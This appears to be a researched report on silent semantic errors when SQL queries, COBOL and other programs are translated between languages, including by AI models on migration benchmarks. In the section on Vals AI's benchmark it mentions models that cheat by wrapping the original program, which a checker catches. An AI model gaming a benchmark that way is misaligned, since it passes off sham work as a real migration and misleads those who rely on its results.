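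The two failed queries involved similar differences in meaning. In at least one, RISE left PostgreSQL's `||` unchanged, although MySQL treats it as OR. Both engines returned an empty result on the test data, so the automatic comparison passed and only the manual check exposed the error.

### Why published scores disagree

Several groups have measured the same task on other collections of queries, and each group filtered its collection differently.

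Lin and colleagues assembled 6,402 translation tasks with six target engines. About half come from realistic questions about SQLite databases and half from the test suites of MySQL and PostgreSQL. They discarded everything that conformed to the 1992 standard, so nearly every task requires some change of syntax. GPT-4o scored highest of the seven models, at 70%.

*PARROT*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, made its collection harder still by dropping queries that the target engine's grammar already accepted, and then those that a small language model could translate. Of the 598 pairs left, 343 come from ByteDance, where senior SQL experts had rewritten them by hand.

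*DialectEvo* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) filtered in the opposite direction. It started from 1,534 queries and kept those verified to return equivalent results on different engines. This removes ambiguous queries, which makes the comparison between tools fair, but it probably removes difficult ones too.

| Study | Queries included | Translations | Best score with a plain prompt | SQLGlot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
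| Xie and colleagues | Analytical queries and stored procedures | 143 | 76% (GPT-4o) | 76% of queries, 0% of procedures |
| Lin and colleagues | Only statements outside the 1992 standard | 6,402 | 70% (GPT-4o) | 5–8% |
| Zhou and colleagues (PARROT) | Only queries that a small model failed to translate | 598 | 42–61%, depending on the target | Not reported |
| Gao and colleagues (DialectEvo) | Only queries with verifiable results | About 1,400–1,500 in each of 12 directions | 79–98% (GPT-5-mini) | 72.5–97.2% |

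SQLGlot's scores range from 5% to 97%. Its rules changed too little between versions to account for that, so the choice of queries must explain most of the range. That choice presumably also explains much of the difference between GPT-4o's scores and GPT-5-mini's.

A benchmark from the same group gives a rough indication of how much such filtering can matter. For *UNIQL*, Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) translated 1,534 SQLite queries into 15 other dialects, using first SQLGlot, then GPT-5-mini with up to three rounds of feedback, then rules derived from earlier failures, and finally human annotators. The benchmark tests whether models can write SQL from English questions, so its scores do not measure translation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 54.63%. It scored 59.1% on queries that SQLGlot had been able to translate, but only 14.6% on those that had needed the derived rules. Queries that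 are hard to translate automatically are also much harder for models to write, so a benchmark that omits them makes translation look easier than it would be in a real migration.

In UNIQL, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered only 20.14% of the questions correctly in all 16 dialects. Of the questions it got right in SQLite, about a third were ones it answered correctly in all the other dialects too. The questions and data were the same in every dialect, so misunderstanding the English can't fully explain the uneven results.

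Hybrid systems vary just as much. *CrackSQL* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides a query into small operations and translates only those that cause problems in the target dialect. The system looks up the matching features in both dialects' documentation to guide the language model. If an operation doesn't contain enough context, the system adds the surrounding code and tries again.

When they instead gave GPT-4o whole Oracle queries, it renamed columns, used data types from the wrong dialect and added clauses that weren't in the source. CrackSQL made no errors in four of their five categories. It scored between 87.59% and 99.13% in tests by Gao and colleagues, but Xie and colleagues measured 80.81% on the TPC-DS queries and 4.55% on stored procedures, most of which CrackSQL marked as impossible to translate.

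Of CrackSQL's 19 failures on TPC-DS, 14 changed the meaning of the query. In one, CrackSQL wrongly treated INTERSECT as unsupported in MySQL and replaced it with UNION. INTERSECT returns rows that appear in both of two results, while UNION returns rows that appear in either. A query for customers who had bought both online and in a shop would therefore return everyone who had bought through either channel.

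### What feedback can and cannot fix

DialectEvo is another hybrid. It tries SQLGlot first and passes failures to GPT-5-mini, which gets up to three retries, guided by error messages and mismatched results. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, turns the remaining failures into written rules for later attempts. From PostgreSQL to Oracle, SQLGlot alone scored 78.98%. Adding GPT-5-mini raised the score to 86.10%, adding the feedback raised it to 98.19%, and adding three rounds of rules raised it to 99.60%. Final scores in the other 11 translation directions were between 98.67% and 99.80%.

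These impressive results suggest that models can repair most of their mistakes once they see them. However, DialectEvo scores translations by the same comparison that it uses for feedback. If a mistake doesn't change the result on the benchmark's databases, the model gets no signal to correct it and the score doesn't drop. Gao and colleagues describe the scores as empirical evidence rather than a guarantee of equivalence. Xie and colleagues' lower figures include a check by hand, so they reflect a stricter test and are harder to dismiss.

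### How many translations run but return something else?

A single accuracy figure combines translations that fail visibly with those that fail silently. Zhou and colleagues report the two separately for the 343 ByteDance queries, which go from a variant of PostgreSQL to the syntax of ClickHouse, an engine for analysing large amounts of data. The table shows their results alongside those of Xie and colleagues and of An and Rigger's audit of PARROT's reference translations. The last column gives wrong results as a percentage of the translations that ran.

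| Study | Translator | Items | Ran | Ran but wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 143 | 130 | 21 | 16% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o, with help | 143 | 136 | 12 | 9% |
| Xie and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, plain prompt | 143 | 129 | 27 | 21% |
| Xie and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, with help | 143 | 134 | 16 | 12% |
| Zhou and colleagues (PARROT) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 343 | 83 | 5 | 6% |
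| Zhou and colleagues (PARROT) | o3-mini | 343 | 201 | 15 | 7% |
| Zhou and colleagues (PARROT) | GPT-4o | 343 | 82 | 7 | 9% |
| Zhou and colleagues (PARROT) | o1-preview | 343 | 193 | 26 | 13% |
| Zhou and colleagues (PARROT) | DeepSeek-V3 | 343 | 137 | 25 | 18% |
| An and Rigger | PARROT's reference translations | 867 | 696 | 73 | 10% |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 76% in the first row and 22% on the ByteDance queries, but the share of wrong results among its translations that run differs far less. A team that relies on the target engine to reject bad translations can therefore expect a noticeable share of wrong ones to get through, even with easy queries. The ByteDance figures may overstate the problem a little, since Zhou and colleagues require identical formatting, precision and row order.

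Whether a mistake is silent can depend on the type of one column. One ByteDance query adds a percent sign to a rate if the rate is not NULL. In its translation, o3-mini replaced the test for NULL with a test for an empty string. Because the column held numbers, ClickHouse couldn't compare it with a string and stopped with an error. If the column had held text, the translation would have run without an error but returned an empty string in some rows where the original query returned only a percent sign.

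Lin and colleagues sorted 300 failures by cause. The largest single category, at 21%, was a missing dialect feature, such as a storage setting that ClickHouse requires. Syntax errors of all kinds made up 46%. Their other labels don't show how many failures were silent. For example, one error they label "semantic" is a comparison that PostgreSQL rejects. They also score changes to data by counting the affected rows, so an UPDATE that writes the wrong value to the right number of rows would pass.

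### Mistakes in the benchmarks

The reference answers in a benchmark can contain the same faults as the translations. *PARROT* opens with a query that GPT-4o supposedly failed to move from PostgreSQL to MySQL:

```
SELECT customer_id, 1 / col AS ratio
FROM sales;
```

Zhou and colleagues say the translation should contain `1 / NULLIF(col, 0)`, because otherwise MySQL stops with error 1365, "Division by 0", when the column contains a zero. But as in the revenue-per-visit example, dividing by zero in a MySQL SELECT returns NULL with at most a warning, so adding NULLIF doesn't change the result. The warning becomes an error only when a statement such as INSERT writes the result to a table under strict settings.

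The recommended translation also does not account for two real differences. PostgreSQL stops with an error when dividing by zero, and it drops the fractional part of the result if the column holds whole numbers.

An and Rigger also found the second problem in PARROT's reference translations. Most of the silent differences on MySQL came from automatic type conversion, as when a division slash is copied unchanged. A benchmark that graded results against such a reference would mark a translator wrong for preserving the original behaviour. Lin and colleagues found that 2% of the failures they examined were not errors.

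Small samples add further uncertainty. PARROT's scores for translation into MySQL are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that they are based on 34 queries. If so, DeepSeek-R1 32B's lead over GPT-4o there, 58.82% to 50.00%, is a difference of three queries.

### A November 2026 audit

The most recent of these studies, *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), covers an agent that moves code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and stores its experience for later tasks. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues set out to show that the agent learns, but found problems with how they were measuring this.

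The first measure compared the agent's output with a related example from the PostgreSQL documentation. A program that copied the stored answer for the most similar Oracle example scored 0.222, while the best system with a language model scored 0.163. Copying did well because 72% of the test items shared their reference answer with an item in the training data. The reference answers were also only examples on the same topic as the Oracle code, not translations of it, so the score was a poor measure of whether a translation would work.

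The researchers then ran 216 to 224 real units of PL/SQL code and compared the results with Oracle's. Of the translations that PostgreSQL accepted, 10–22% were incorrect, which is close to the range in the table above. However, PostgreSQL can accept a procedure without running it, so some of the incorrect translations may have caused visible errors later. An agent that did nothing also scored well on measures that reward the absence of reported errors.

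Corrections under human supervision raised the number of clearly correct results from 98 of 216 to 167 of 224, which left a quarter of the units without a clearly correct translation.

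## What changes silently when legacy programs move to modern languages?

Much of how a COBOL program divides, rounds and sorts depends on declarations at the top of the program, whereas in SQL the engine decides. A translator that copies only the COBOL program's logic can therefore change the results. COBOL dates from around 1960 and still runs much of banking, insurance and government. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 220 billion lines still in use. Unless stated otherwise, the COBOL rules below come from IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS 6.3 Language Reference* (2024), the manual for IBM's mainframe compiler.

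### Fields that cut numbers to size

A COBOL program describes each field with a PICTURE (PIC) clause, in which 9 stands for a digit, S for a sign and V for the position of the decimal point. `PIC S999V9` therefore holds values from −999.9 to +999.9. The V takes up no storage because the compiler keeps track of where the point belongs. Programmers call such numbers fixed-point decimals.

When a result has more decimal places than its field, COBOL drops the extra digits. It rounds only if the statement includes the word ROUNDED. This program calculates a month's interest at 5% a year:

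```
01 MONTHLY-RATE  PIC V9(4).
01 BALANCE       PIC 9(5)V99 VALUE 10000.00.
01 INTEREST      PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE MONTHLY-RATE = 0.05 / 12
COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * MONTHLY-RATE
```

One twelfth of 5% is 0.0041666..., but the COBOL rate field keeps only .0041, so a month's interest on 10,000 is 41.00. A Python version that stores the rate in an ordinary variable gives 41.67 after rounding, even though its two calculations match the COBOL line by line. The textbook answer is also 41.67, but customers have been receiving 41.00, and the code doesn't show whether the four-digit rate was a term of the account or an oversight.

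Minus signs can disappear in the same way. If a program moves −50.00 to a field declared without an S, the field receives 50.00. A Python variable would keep the minus sign, so adding the value to a total later would lower the total by 50 instead of raising it by 50, as the old program does.

Fields for printing have PICTURE clauses too. In one of IBM's examples, the value +6555.556 becomes `555.55+` in a field described as `999.99+`, losing its first digit. An ordinary Java formatting function would print 6555.56.

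In COBOL, the remainder of a division can depend on how the quotient field is declared. COBOL calculates the remainder by multiplying the quotient by the divisor and subtracting the product from the original number. If the quotient field holds whole numbers, 17 divided by 5 gives 3, remainder 2. If the field has one decimal place, the quotient is 3.4 and the remainder is 0. The remainder operators of C and Python return 2 for the same division, regardless of how the quotient is stored.

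### One cent, calculated three ways

Suppose a savings account pays 0.50% a month, and the program rounds the interest to the nearest cent:

```
COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED = BALANCE * RATE / 100
```

The exact interest on a balance of $201.00 is $1.005, and COBOL holds that value exactly. Its ROUNDED option adds one to the last digit kept whenever the first digit dropped is 5 or more, so the customer receives $1.01.

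Python normally stores numbers with decimal points as binary floating point. In `round(201.00 * 0.50 / 100, 2)`, the product 100.5 is exact, but no binary fraction equals 1.005. The closest value Python can store is about 1.0049999999999999, just under the half cent, so Python rounds it down to $1.00.

Python's decimal type, which Blain's checker uses for COBOL fields, holds 1.005 exactly. But by default it rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, so it also returns $1.00. To match COBOL, the translator has to use the ROUND_HALF_UP mode.

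The two faulty versions agree on $201.00, but other balances separate them:

| Balance | Exact interest | COBOL with ROUNDED | Binary floating point | Decimal, half to even | COBOL without ROUNDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201.00 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 203.00 | 1.015 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 229.00 | 1.145 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Floating point gets the last balance right by luck, because the binary number closest to 1.145 lies slightly above it.

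Suppose a bank has a million such accounts, with every number of cents equally common. One balance in 200 produces an exact half cent, and rounding to even underpays half of those. That affects 2,500 customers by one cent each, or $25 a month. The amount is small, but the new ledger no longer matches the old one. A test with 100 random balances would miss the error about 78% of the time.

Mistranslating the word ROUNDED costs 200 times as much. If the translation leaves out the rounding, half the accounts lose a cent each month, or $5,000 in total. The opposite mistake, adding rounding where the COBOL program cuts digits off, seems more likely because most programmers expect money to round to the nearest cent. The bank would then overpay by the same amount.

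Negative amounts can also round differently. Micro Focus, another COBOL vendor, specifies in *The ROUNDED Phrase* that rounding increases the absolute value, so −1.005 becomes −1.01. Java's `Math.round` rounds halves upwards instead, so −100.5 cents becomes −100. Java's BigDecimal type is safer in one respect, because it raises an error if a program reduces the number of decimal places without choosing a rounding rule and digits would be lost.

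Rounding can also happen partway through a calculation. IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision* states that the compiler keeps up to 30 digits for fixed-point intermediate results by default, and that a different setting changes the precision. IBM's *PH64935* describes a fault in versions 5 and 6 of the compiler, which rounded some intermediate values at 33 decimal places instead of 31. This produced different results from version 4.2, so upgrading the compiler could change a program's results even if its source had not been translated.

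### Results too large for their field

Too many digits before the decimal point cause larger errors. Take a payroll program that keeps each employee's pay for the year in a field with four digits before the point:

```
01 YEAR-PAY  PIC 9(4)V99 VALUE 9950.00.

ADD 100.00 TO YEAR-PAY
```

The sum is 10,050.00, but the field holds at most 9,999.99. Enterprise COBOL 6.3 drops the leading 1 and stores 50.00 without reporting an error. If the statement includes the phrase ON SIZE ERROR, the field stays at 9,950.00 and the program runs the instructions that follow the phrase. Python's decimal type stores 10,050.00 because it has no four-digit limit.

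Some programs rely on the limit, even though removing it looks like an improvement. For example, a program may use it to make a four-digit ticket number return to 0000 after 9999. The Python version would continue to 10000, and the extra character would shift everything after it in a fixed-width file.

YEAR-PAY stores its digits as text. For fields that store whole numbers in binary, the result also depends on a compiler option called TRUNC. IBM gives the example of moving 123451 into a binary field that has room for two digits in its PICTURE and occupies two bytes:

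| TRUNC setting | What the compiler keeps | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| STD (the default) | The digits that the PICTURE allows | 51 |
| BIN | The bits that fit in two bytes | −7621 |
| OPT | Whichever is faster | −7621 in this example |

The negative number appears because the lowest 16 bits of 123451 begin with a 1, which marks a negative value. IBM warns that with OPT, nobody can predict the result without inspecting the machine instructions.

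A translator may never see this setting, since it can be in a build script instead of the program. Other compilers have their own versions. Micro Focus' *Truncation Options* describes four choices, provided partly for compatibility with other COBOL systems. On IBM i, a different IBM platform, overflow messages also depend on the kind of number. IBM's *The ON SIZE ERROR Phrase* explains that the phrase enables messages about decimal overflow, while messages about floating-point overflow appear by default.

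### Several meanings for the same bytes

Many COBOL files store money as packed decimal, also called COMP-3. Each byte contains two digits, except the last, which contains one digit and the sign. The amount 123.45 takes three bytes, written 12 34 5C in hexadecimal, where C means plus.

Mainframes usually store text in a character code called EBCDIC, while most other computers use ASCII or an extension of it. If a migration team converts a whole file from EBCDIC as if it contained only text, the numbers in it can change. For example, a packed decimal field can store the amount 123.45 as the bytes 12 34 5C, where the final C is a plus sign. Converting from IBM's code page 037 to Latin-1 turns these bytes into 12 94 2A. IBM mainframes also accept A as a plus sign, so a program that follows the same rule reads the amount as 129.42. Many other amounts would turn into invalid digits and probably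 cause an error, which would be easier to notice.

REDEFINES gives one area of storage two descriptions. This example from IBM's manual uses the same six digits for two kinds of pay:

```
10 SEMI-MONTHLY-PAY  PIC 9999V99.
10 WEEKLY-PAY REDEFINES SEMI-MONTHLY-PAY
                     PIC 999V999.
```

If a program stores 1234.56 as semi-monthly pay and then reads the weekly pay, it gets 123.456. In a Java class with two separate variables, the weekly variable would still hold its earlier value, perhaps zero. This difference doesn't matter if the program only ever reads through the description it last wrote through, but some programs deliberately write through one description and read through the other.

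A translation that keeps two fields overlapping in memory may still change a result if the character encoding changes. In an IBM example, a field contains the text 08, and a second description reads the same bytes as a binary number. The result is −3848 in EBCDIC, but would be 12,344 in ASCII with the same byte order.

Initial values can cause drift even in a short program. Entin and colleagues describe one that reads two strings and prints "foo" if they are equal. With no input, it still prints "foo" under GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler, because GnuCOBOL gives both variables the same starting value. A C translation may compare whatever was already in memory. According to IBM's manual, the starting value is unpredictable unless the program specifies one, so the COBOL program itself might behave differently on a mainframe.

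### Paragraphs that run into each other

COBOL programs divide their instructions into named paragraphs, which look like the functions of a modern language but can behave differently:

```
CALC-FEE.
    ADD 5 TO TOTAL.
ADD-TAX.
    ADD 2 TO TOTAL.
```

`PERFORM CALC-FEE` runs the `CALC-FEE` paragraph and returns, so it adds 5. `PERFORM CALC-FEE THRU ADD-TAX` runs both `CALC-FEE` and `ADD-TAX`, so it adds 7. `GO TO CALC-FEE` also adds 7 if no active `PERFORM` returns at the end of `CALC-FEE`, because the program continues into `ADD-TAX`.

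*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM product that first plans the Java classes for a whole program and then translates each paragraph into a method. A Java method returns to its caller when it finishes. If a translator turned `GO TO CALC-FEE` into a plain call to `calcFee()`, the total would rise by 5 and the tax would disappear. Each paragraph's translation would look correct on its own, so someone has to check how control passes between paragraphs.

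### Letters before digits

Unless the program specifies another order, Enterprise COBOL sorts and merges text in EBCDIC order, which puts lowercase letters first, then capitals, then digits. Java and Python compare these characters in the same order as ASCII, with digits first, then capitals, then lowercase letters.

Suppose two files list sales by branch, both in EBCDIC order. The first contains branches A1 and 15, and the second contains B2 and 15. A merge repeatedly takes whichever of the two next records sorts first, which works only if the files are already in the order it uses. After taking A1, it has to choose between 15 and B2:

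| Order used by the merge | Merged records | Subtotals printed for branch 15 |
|---|---|---|
| EBCDIC | A1, B2, 15, 15 | 1 |
| ASCII | A1, 15, B2, 15 | 2 |

A report program that prints a subtotal whenever the branch changes now lists branch 15 twice, each time with only part of its sales. The grand total is still correct, so a check of it would pass, as would a test that used only numeric branch codes.

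Sorting both files again on the new system fixes the subtotals, although the branches still appear in a different order. It doesn't fix comparisons inside the program. For codes that start with a digit, `IF CODE > 'Z'` is true in EBCDIC but false in ASCII. A faithful translation needs a comparison function that follows the EBCDIC order, at least until someone has checked that nothing depends on that order.

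### Differences between other languages

Programs in newer languages have similar problems, even where the operators look the same. Dividing −7 by 2 in C gives −3, remainder −1, because C drops the fraction. Python's whole-number division rounds down, so it gives −4, remainder 1. Testing whether a number is odd with `n % 2 == 1` therefore works for −7 in Python but not in C. The same difference affects calendar code. If Monday is day 0, five days before Wednesday is `(2 - 5) % 7`, which gives 4 (Friday) in Python but −3 in C.

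Integer overflow has different results in different languages, and sometimes in different builds of the same program. A typical C `int` holds values up to 2,147,483,647, or about $21 million counted in cents. The C standard doesn't define what happens if a program adds one more. In many programs the value wraps around to a large negative number, but a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and remove a check such as `if (x + 1 < x)`. By default, Rust stops with an error in debug builds but wraps around in release builds, so a team could test one behaviour and ship the other. Python integers have no such fixed limit, so adding one gives the next number.

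Leroy's refinement standard permits any of these results, so a translation can meet it and still break a program that has depended on wraparound for years. The C standard does require wraparound for unsigned numbers, and checksums often use it. A Python translation has to discard the extra bits explicitly, and a Rust translation should use Rust's wrapping operations so that debug and release builds agree.

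Fortran, the language of many scientific programs, stores a table column by column, while C stores it row by row. If a C program reads a raw file from a Fortran program without allowing for this, a square table comes out with its rows and columns swapped. The mistake would not show in a table of distances between cities, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.

The layout can also affect a sum. Suppose a table has 10,000,000,000,000,000 and 1 in its first row, and −10,000,000,000,000,000 and 1 in its second. Adding column by column cancels the large numbers first and gives 2. Adding row by row gives 1, because double-precision numbers of that size are 2 apart, so adding 1 to the first large number leaves it unchanged.

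A translator might reorder the arithmetic in a loop to make it faster in C, which can change the results. Most of the differences are tiny, so scientific teams usually accept results within a tolerance instead of requiring identical digits. The teams have to choose that tolerance, and a generous one can hide a real mistake.

### The old program as the only full specification

Language manuals can explain what a COBOL statement does, but not what the business needs. Entin and colleagues note that documentation is often sparse and that the original developers are retiring. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a benchmark from the coding-agent company Factory, gives the example of insurance programs that calculate deductibles. The code may contain rules about shared payments and regulatory limits that nobody has written down anywhere else.

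Legacy code may also contain accidents that people have come to rely on. IBM's *Make some BINARY data types immune to TRUNC compiler option* (2013) is a request from a customer who uses the loss of leading digits on purpose, for example to get the remainder after division by 10, and who points out that the program stops working if someone compiles it with TRUNC(BIN). A reader who saw only the source could easily mistake the missing digits for a bug.

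IBM has changed its own compiler to protect such programs. *PI90560* concerns newer versions that, under TRUNC(OPT), could remove code on the assumption that a binary field never exceeds its PICTURE. They could remove a test for whether a four-digit field is above 9,999, even though its two bytes can hold 32,767. In another case, IBM restored the way version 4.2 compared binary fields, even for data that broke the rules. IBM changed the compiler when it could have told customers to correct their data, which is fairly strong evidence that working systems depend on behaviour outside the language's rules.

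A migration team's reference therefore has to include the compiler version, its options and real data files as well as the source code. Without them, a wrong business rule can be hard to recognise. In one of Tchourakov and colleagues' payroll tasks, an AI agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The program ran and passed 24 of the 29 tests, and either amount would look normal on a payslip.

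## How faithfully do AI systems now migrate whole programs?

The best AI models now reproduce about 70% of a program's tested behaviour when they rewrite it in another language, but they seldom reproduce all of it. These results come from Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of whole programs rather than single queries or functions. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led version 1.0 with 69.83%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%.

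Each model works offline with the source program and written instructions, and submits a program in the target language. Vals AI builds that program and runs hidden tests on it. The score, or pass rate, is the share of these tests that the program passes. A separate checker gives a submission zero if the model cheated, for example by wrapping the original program.

Thirty of the source programs are open-source command-line tools written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. Each model translates every tool into the other four languages, which makes 120 migrations with roughly 100 to 400 tests each. The other ten source programs are in COBOL, and the models convert them to Java. Some are open source, and others are synthetic business systems made for the benchmark. Their tests cover file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and data that must persist between runs.

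Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.89% and Sonnet 5 scored 44.39%, both well below Sonnet 5.5. The target language makes little difference on average, with mean pass rates across all 79 models ranging from 21.90% for Rust to 23.13% for Java. Individual models vary more between languages. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 76.6% when translating into Java but only 55.6% into Rust.

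### Pass rate and exact reproduction

A bank can't switch off its old ledger program if the translation reproduces only 70% of it. How many translations pass every test is therefore a more useful figure for anyone replacing an old system. Vals AI calls passing every test "fully reproducing" a program.

In an analysis from when GPT-6 Astra still led the ranking, Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 had fully reproduced 6 of the 120 command-line tool migrations and no other model had fully reproduced any. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have since overtaken Astra, so the count may have changed.

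Astra had a higher average test pass rate than Fable 5, 67.5% against 60.1%. It passed at least half of the tests in 89 migrations, compared with 73 for Fable 5. But Fable 5 produced all six exact copies, so a choice based on average pass rate would have favored Astra, which produced none.

A short calculation shows how a high pass rate can go with almost no exact copies. Suppose that a translation has the same chance, p, of passing each of n tests, and that the tests are independent. Then:

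P(passes all n tests) = pⁿ

| Chance of passing each test | All of 100 tests | All of 200 tests | All of 400 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 37% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

With 200 tests, a translation needs a 99.65% chance of passing each one to have even odds of passing them all. A four-point leaderboard gain, from 95% to 99%, makes a translation about sixty times as likely to pass all 100 tests in a 100-test suite.

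Real tests aren't independent. One mistake in reading dates can make every test that involves a date fail, while the rest of the program works correctly. Clustered failures like these make exact copies more likely than they appear from the table, because the same number of failed tests comes from fewer mistakes.

The average alone gives very little information about how the failures are spread across programs. An average pass rate of 70% across 120 migrations could mean that 84 pass every test and 36 fail every test, or that each one passes 70% of its tests. The owner could put 84 programs into service in the first case and none in the second. The command-line results are much closer to the second case.

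A migrated program can pass every test without being semantically equivalent to the original. Even if 200 tests were a random sample of the program's real workload, passing them all would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

### A strange ceiling in the COBOL results

The COBOL results follow a different pattern, which the overall scores hide. Each of the 40 source programs has equal weight in the overall score, so the command-line tools count for three quarters of it and the COBOL programs for one quarter. The COBOL score is therefore four times the overall score minus three times the command-line score. For Sonnet 5.5 this is 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8, or about 70%. The last column below gives the result of the same calculation for eight models:

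| Model | Overall | Command-line tools | COBOL to Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 69.8% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | 67.5% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | 63.5% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.06% | 60.1% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.62% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.39% | 36.3% | 69% |
| GLM 5.2 | 37.87% | 27.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.10% | 1.5% | 60% |

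Allowing for rounding, 14 of the top 20 models score 70%, and none of the 79 scores higher. Kimi K3 almost never managed to translate a command-line tool but reached 60% on COBOL.

With ten programs of equal weight, the most likely explanation is that most models passed all the tests for seven programs and none for the other three. The scores of 60% and 40% fit this too, since each additional program that fails every test lowers the score by ten points. If so, models often reproduced the tested behaviour of the COBOL programs exactly, although they very rarely did so for the command-line tools.

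The three remaining programs may be hard, but a fault in the tests or the build process seems at least as likely if no model can pass a single test for them while a weak one solves six others. Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which has revised test suites and a different agent harness, Pi. An agent harness is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and keep working over many steps. Because both the tests and the harness changed, a higher score on version 1.1 doesn't by itself show that models have improved.

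COBOL scores had reached a ceiling and no longer distinguished good models from mediocre ones, which affects how to read the rapid progress in the overall ranking. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have nearly the same COBOL score, so almost all of the improvement between them came from the command-line tools.

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from 19 October 2026, reports that the company's latest models are better at building and migrating software in languages with little training material. OpenAI developed two evaluations after developers and business customers said that coding models often struggle with such languages. In one, a model must build a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. The other tests whether a model can move existing COBOL programs to another language while preserving their behaviour, the same goal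 that Vals AI set. Because OpenAI both sells the models and designed the evaluations, outside tests deserve more weight where the results differ.

Results for COBOL are much worse on Factory's Legacy-Bench. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL, although COBOL makes up less than half of the benchmark. Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that the language itself is the bottleneck, whether the task is to fix, write or migrate a program.

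The models did worst at fixing COBOL bugs, which Tchourakov and colleagues attribute to the lack of error messages. In other tasks, an agent whose first attempt fails can see why and try again, but a wrong field declaration in COBOL produces normal-looking output, so the agent has no reason to look further. Bug fixing is also harder to check than migration, because the running source program contains the bug and can't serve as the reference.

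That explains only part of the disagreement with Vals AI, since Legacy-Bench found migration difficult as well. The choice of programs probably explains more. Vals AI used only ten COBOL programs, and the traps described in the previous section, such as compiler options and fields that drop digits, lower a score only if some test exercises them. Factory sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in how difficult people think this work is, although it isn't obvious which direction any bias would take.

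### Small programs and large ones

An earlier study, *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, February 2026), measured how agents' results change with project size. It tested them on 21 open-source projects of 14 to 211,000 lines, in eight languages. The researchers all work at the company Modelcode AI. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

Li and colleagues tested each program only through typed commands or web requests, so they could run the same 11,616 hidden tests on the source and the translation without translating the tests. They first checked that the source program passed all of its own tests.

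The average pass rate fell with program size, from 91.3% for programs under 10,000 lines to 66.9% for those between 10,000 and 50,000 lines and 15.3% for larger ones. The first figure covers only three programs, the longest of which had about 2,500 lines. The shortest, with 14 lines and six tests, does little more than return a greeting. One agent failed every test of a 762-line task manager. Without that result, the average for small programs would have been 99.6%.

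Of the 84 runs, 15 passed every test. The largest program that any agent reproduced exactly was jmespath, a language for querying data, with 19,300 lines and 888 tests. No agent exactly reproduced any of the programs over 20,000 lines. As with Fable 5 and Astra, the ranking by exact copies differs from the ranking by average pass rate. The Codex agent had the lowest average pass rate, 30.4%, but the most exact copies, five.

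On large projects, the agents tended to stop early. Hugo, a program for building websites, has 122,000 lines, but Codex submitted only 1,059. For the task manager taskwarrior, agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of its more than 52 commands. Runs averaged 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the agent, although the limit was four hours.

Newer systems work for longer on each task. On Vals AI's benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 took an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes per task, at a cost of about $76, but GPT-6 Astra scored only two points lower in under an hour. Scores on the command-line tools have improved so much since the spring that the 15.3% figure for large programs is probably out of date, though larger programs may well still be harder.

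### Which of these failures are silent?

A missing command lowers the pass rate but isn't silent drift, because the program reports an error as soon as somebody types the command. Two of the failures that Li and colleagues describe show that the pass rate is a poor measure of silent drift.

One agent's translation of Tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, miscounted lines by one and failed 96% of the tests. The same agent's translation of Charcoal, a tool for managing changes to code, contained a syntax error that stopped the program from loading, and it passed 0.5% of the tests.

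The two scores are almost equally bad, but nobody could put the broken charcoal into service by mistake, whereas the faulty tokei would run normally. If it reported 121 lines for a 120-line file, most users would have no reason to doubt it. The tests caught the error easily because nearly all of them involved a line count. If the same mistake had affected only one rarely used option, the pass rate would have been close to 100%.

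A more dangerous fault appeared in the translations of gitleaks, a tool that searches code for passwords and keys left there by accident. It finds them with regular expressions, patterns that describe text. The agents translated it from Go to Rust, whose standard pattern engines don't support exactly the same syntax, so some patterns that work in one engine match the wrong text in the other or fail silently. The two agents based on GPT-5.2 passed only 2.9% and 5.7% of the tests, while the two based on Opus 4.5 passed more than 90%.

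If a scanner's patterns fail silently, it reports no leaked passwords, just as it would for clean code. The agent can copy every pattern correctly and still change what the program does, as with the division slash in SQL.

Some of the larger programs failed in a partly hidden way. Prettier rearranges code into a standard layout, but Codex's version returned its input unchanged. Although it failed every test, its output would still be valid code, and someone who tried it on a file that already had the right layout would see the correct result.

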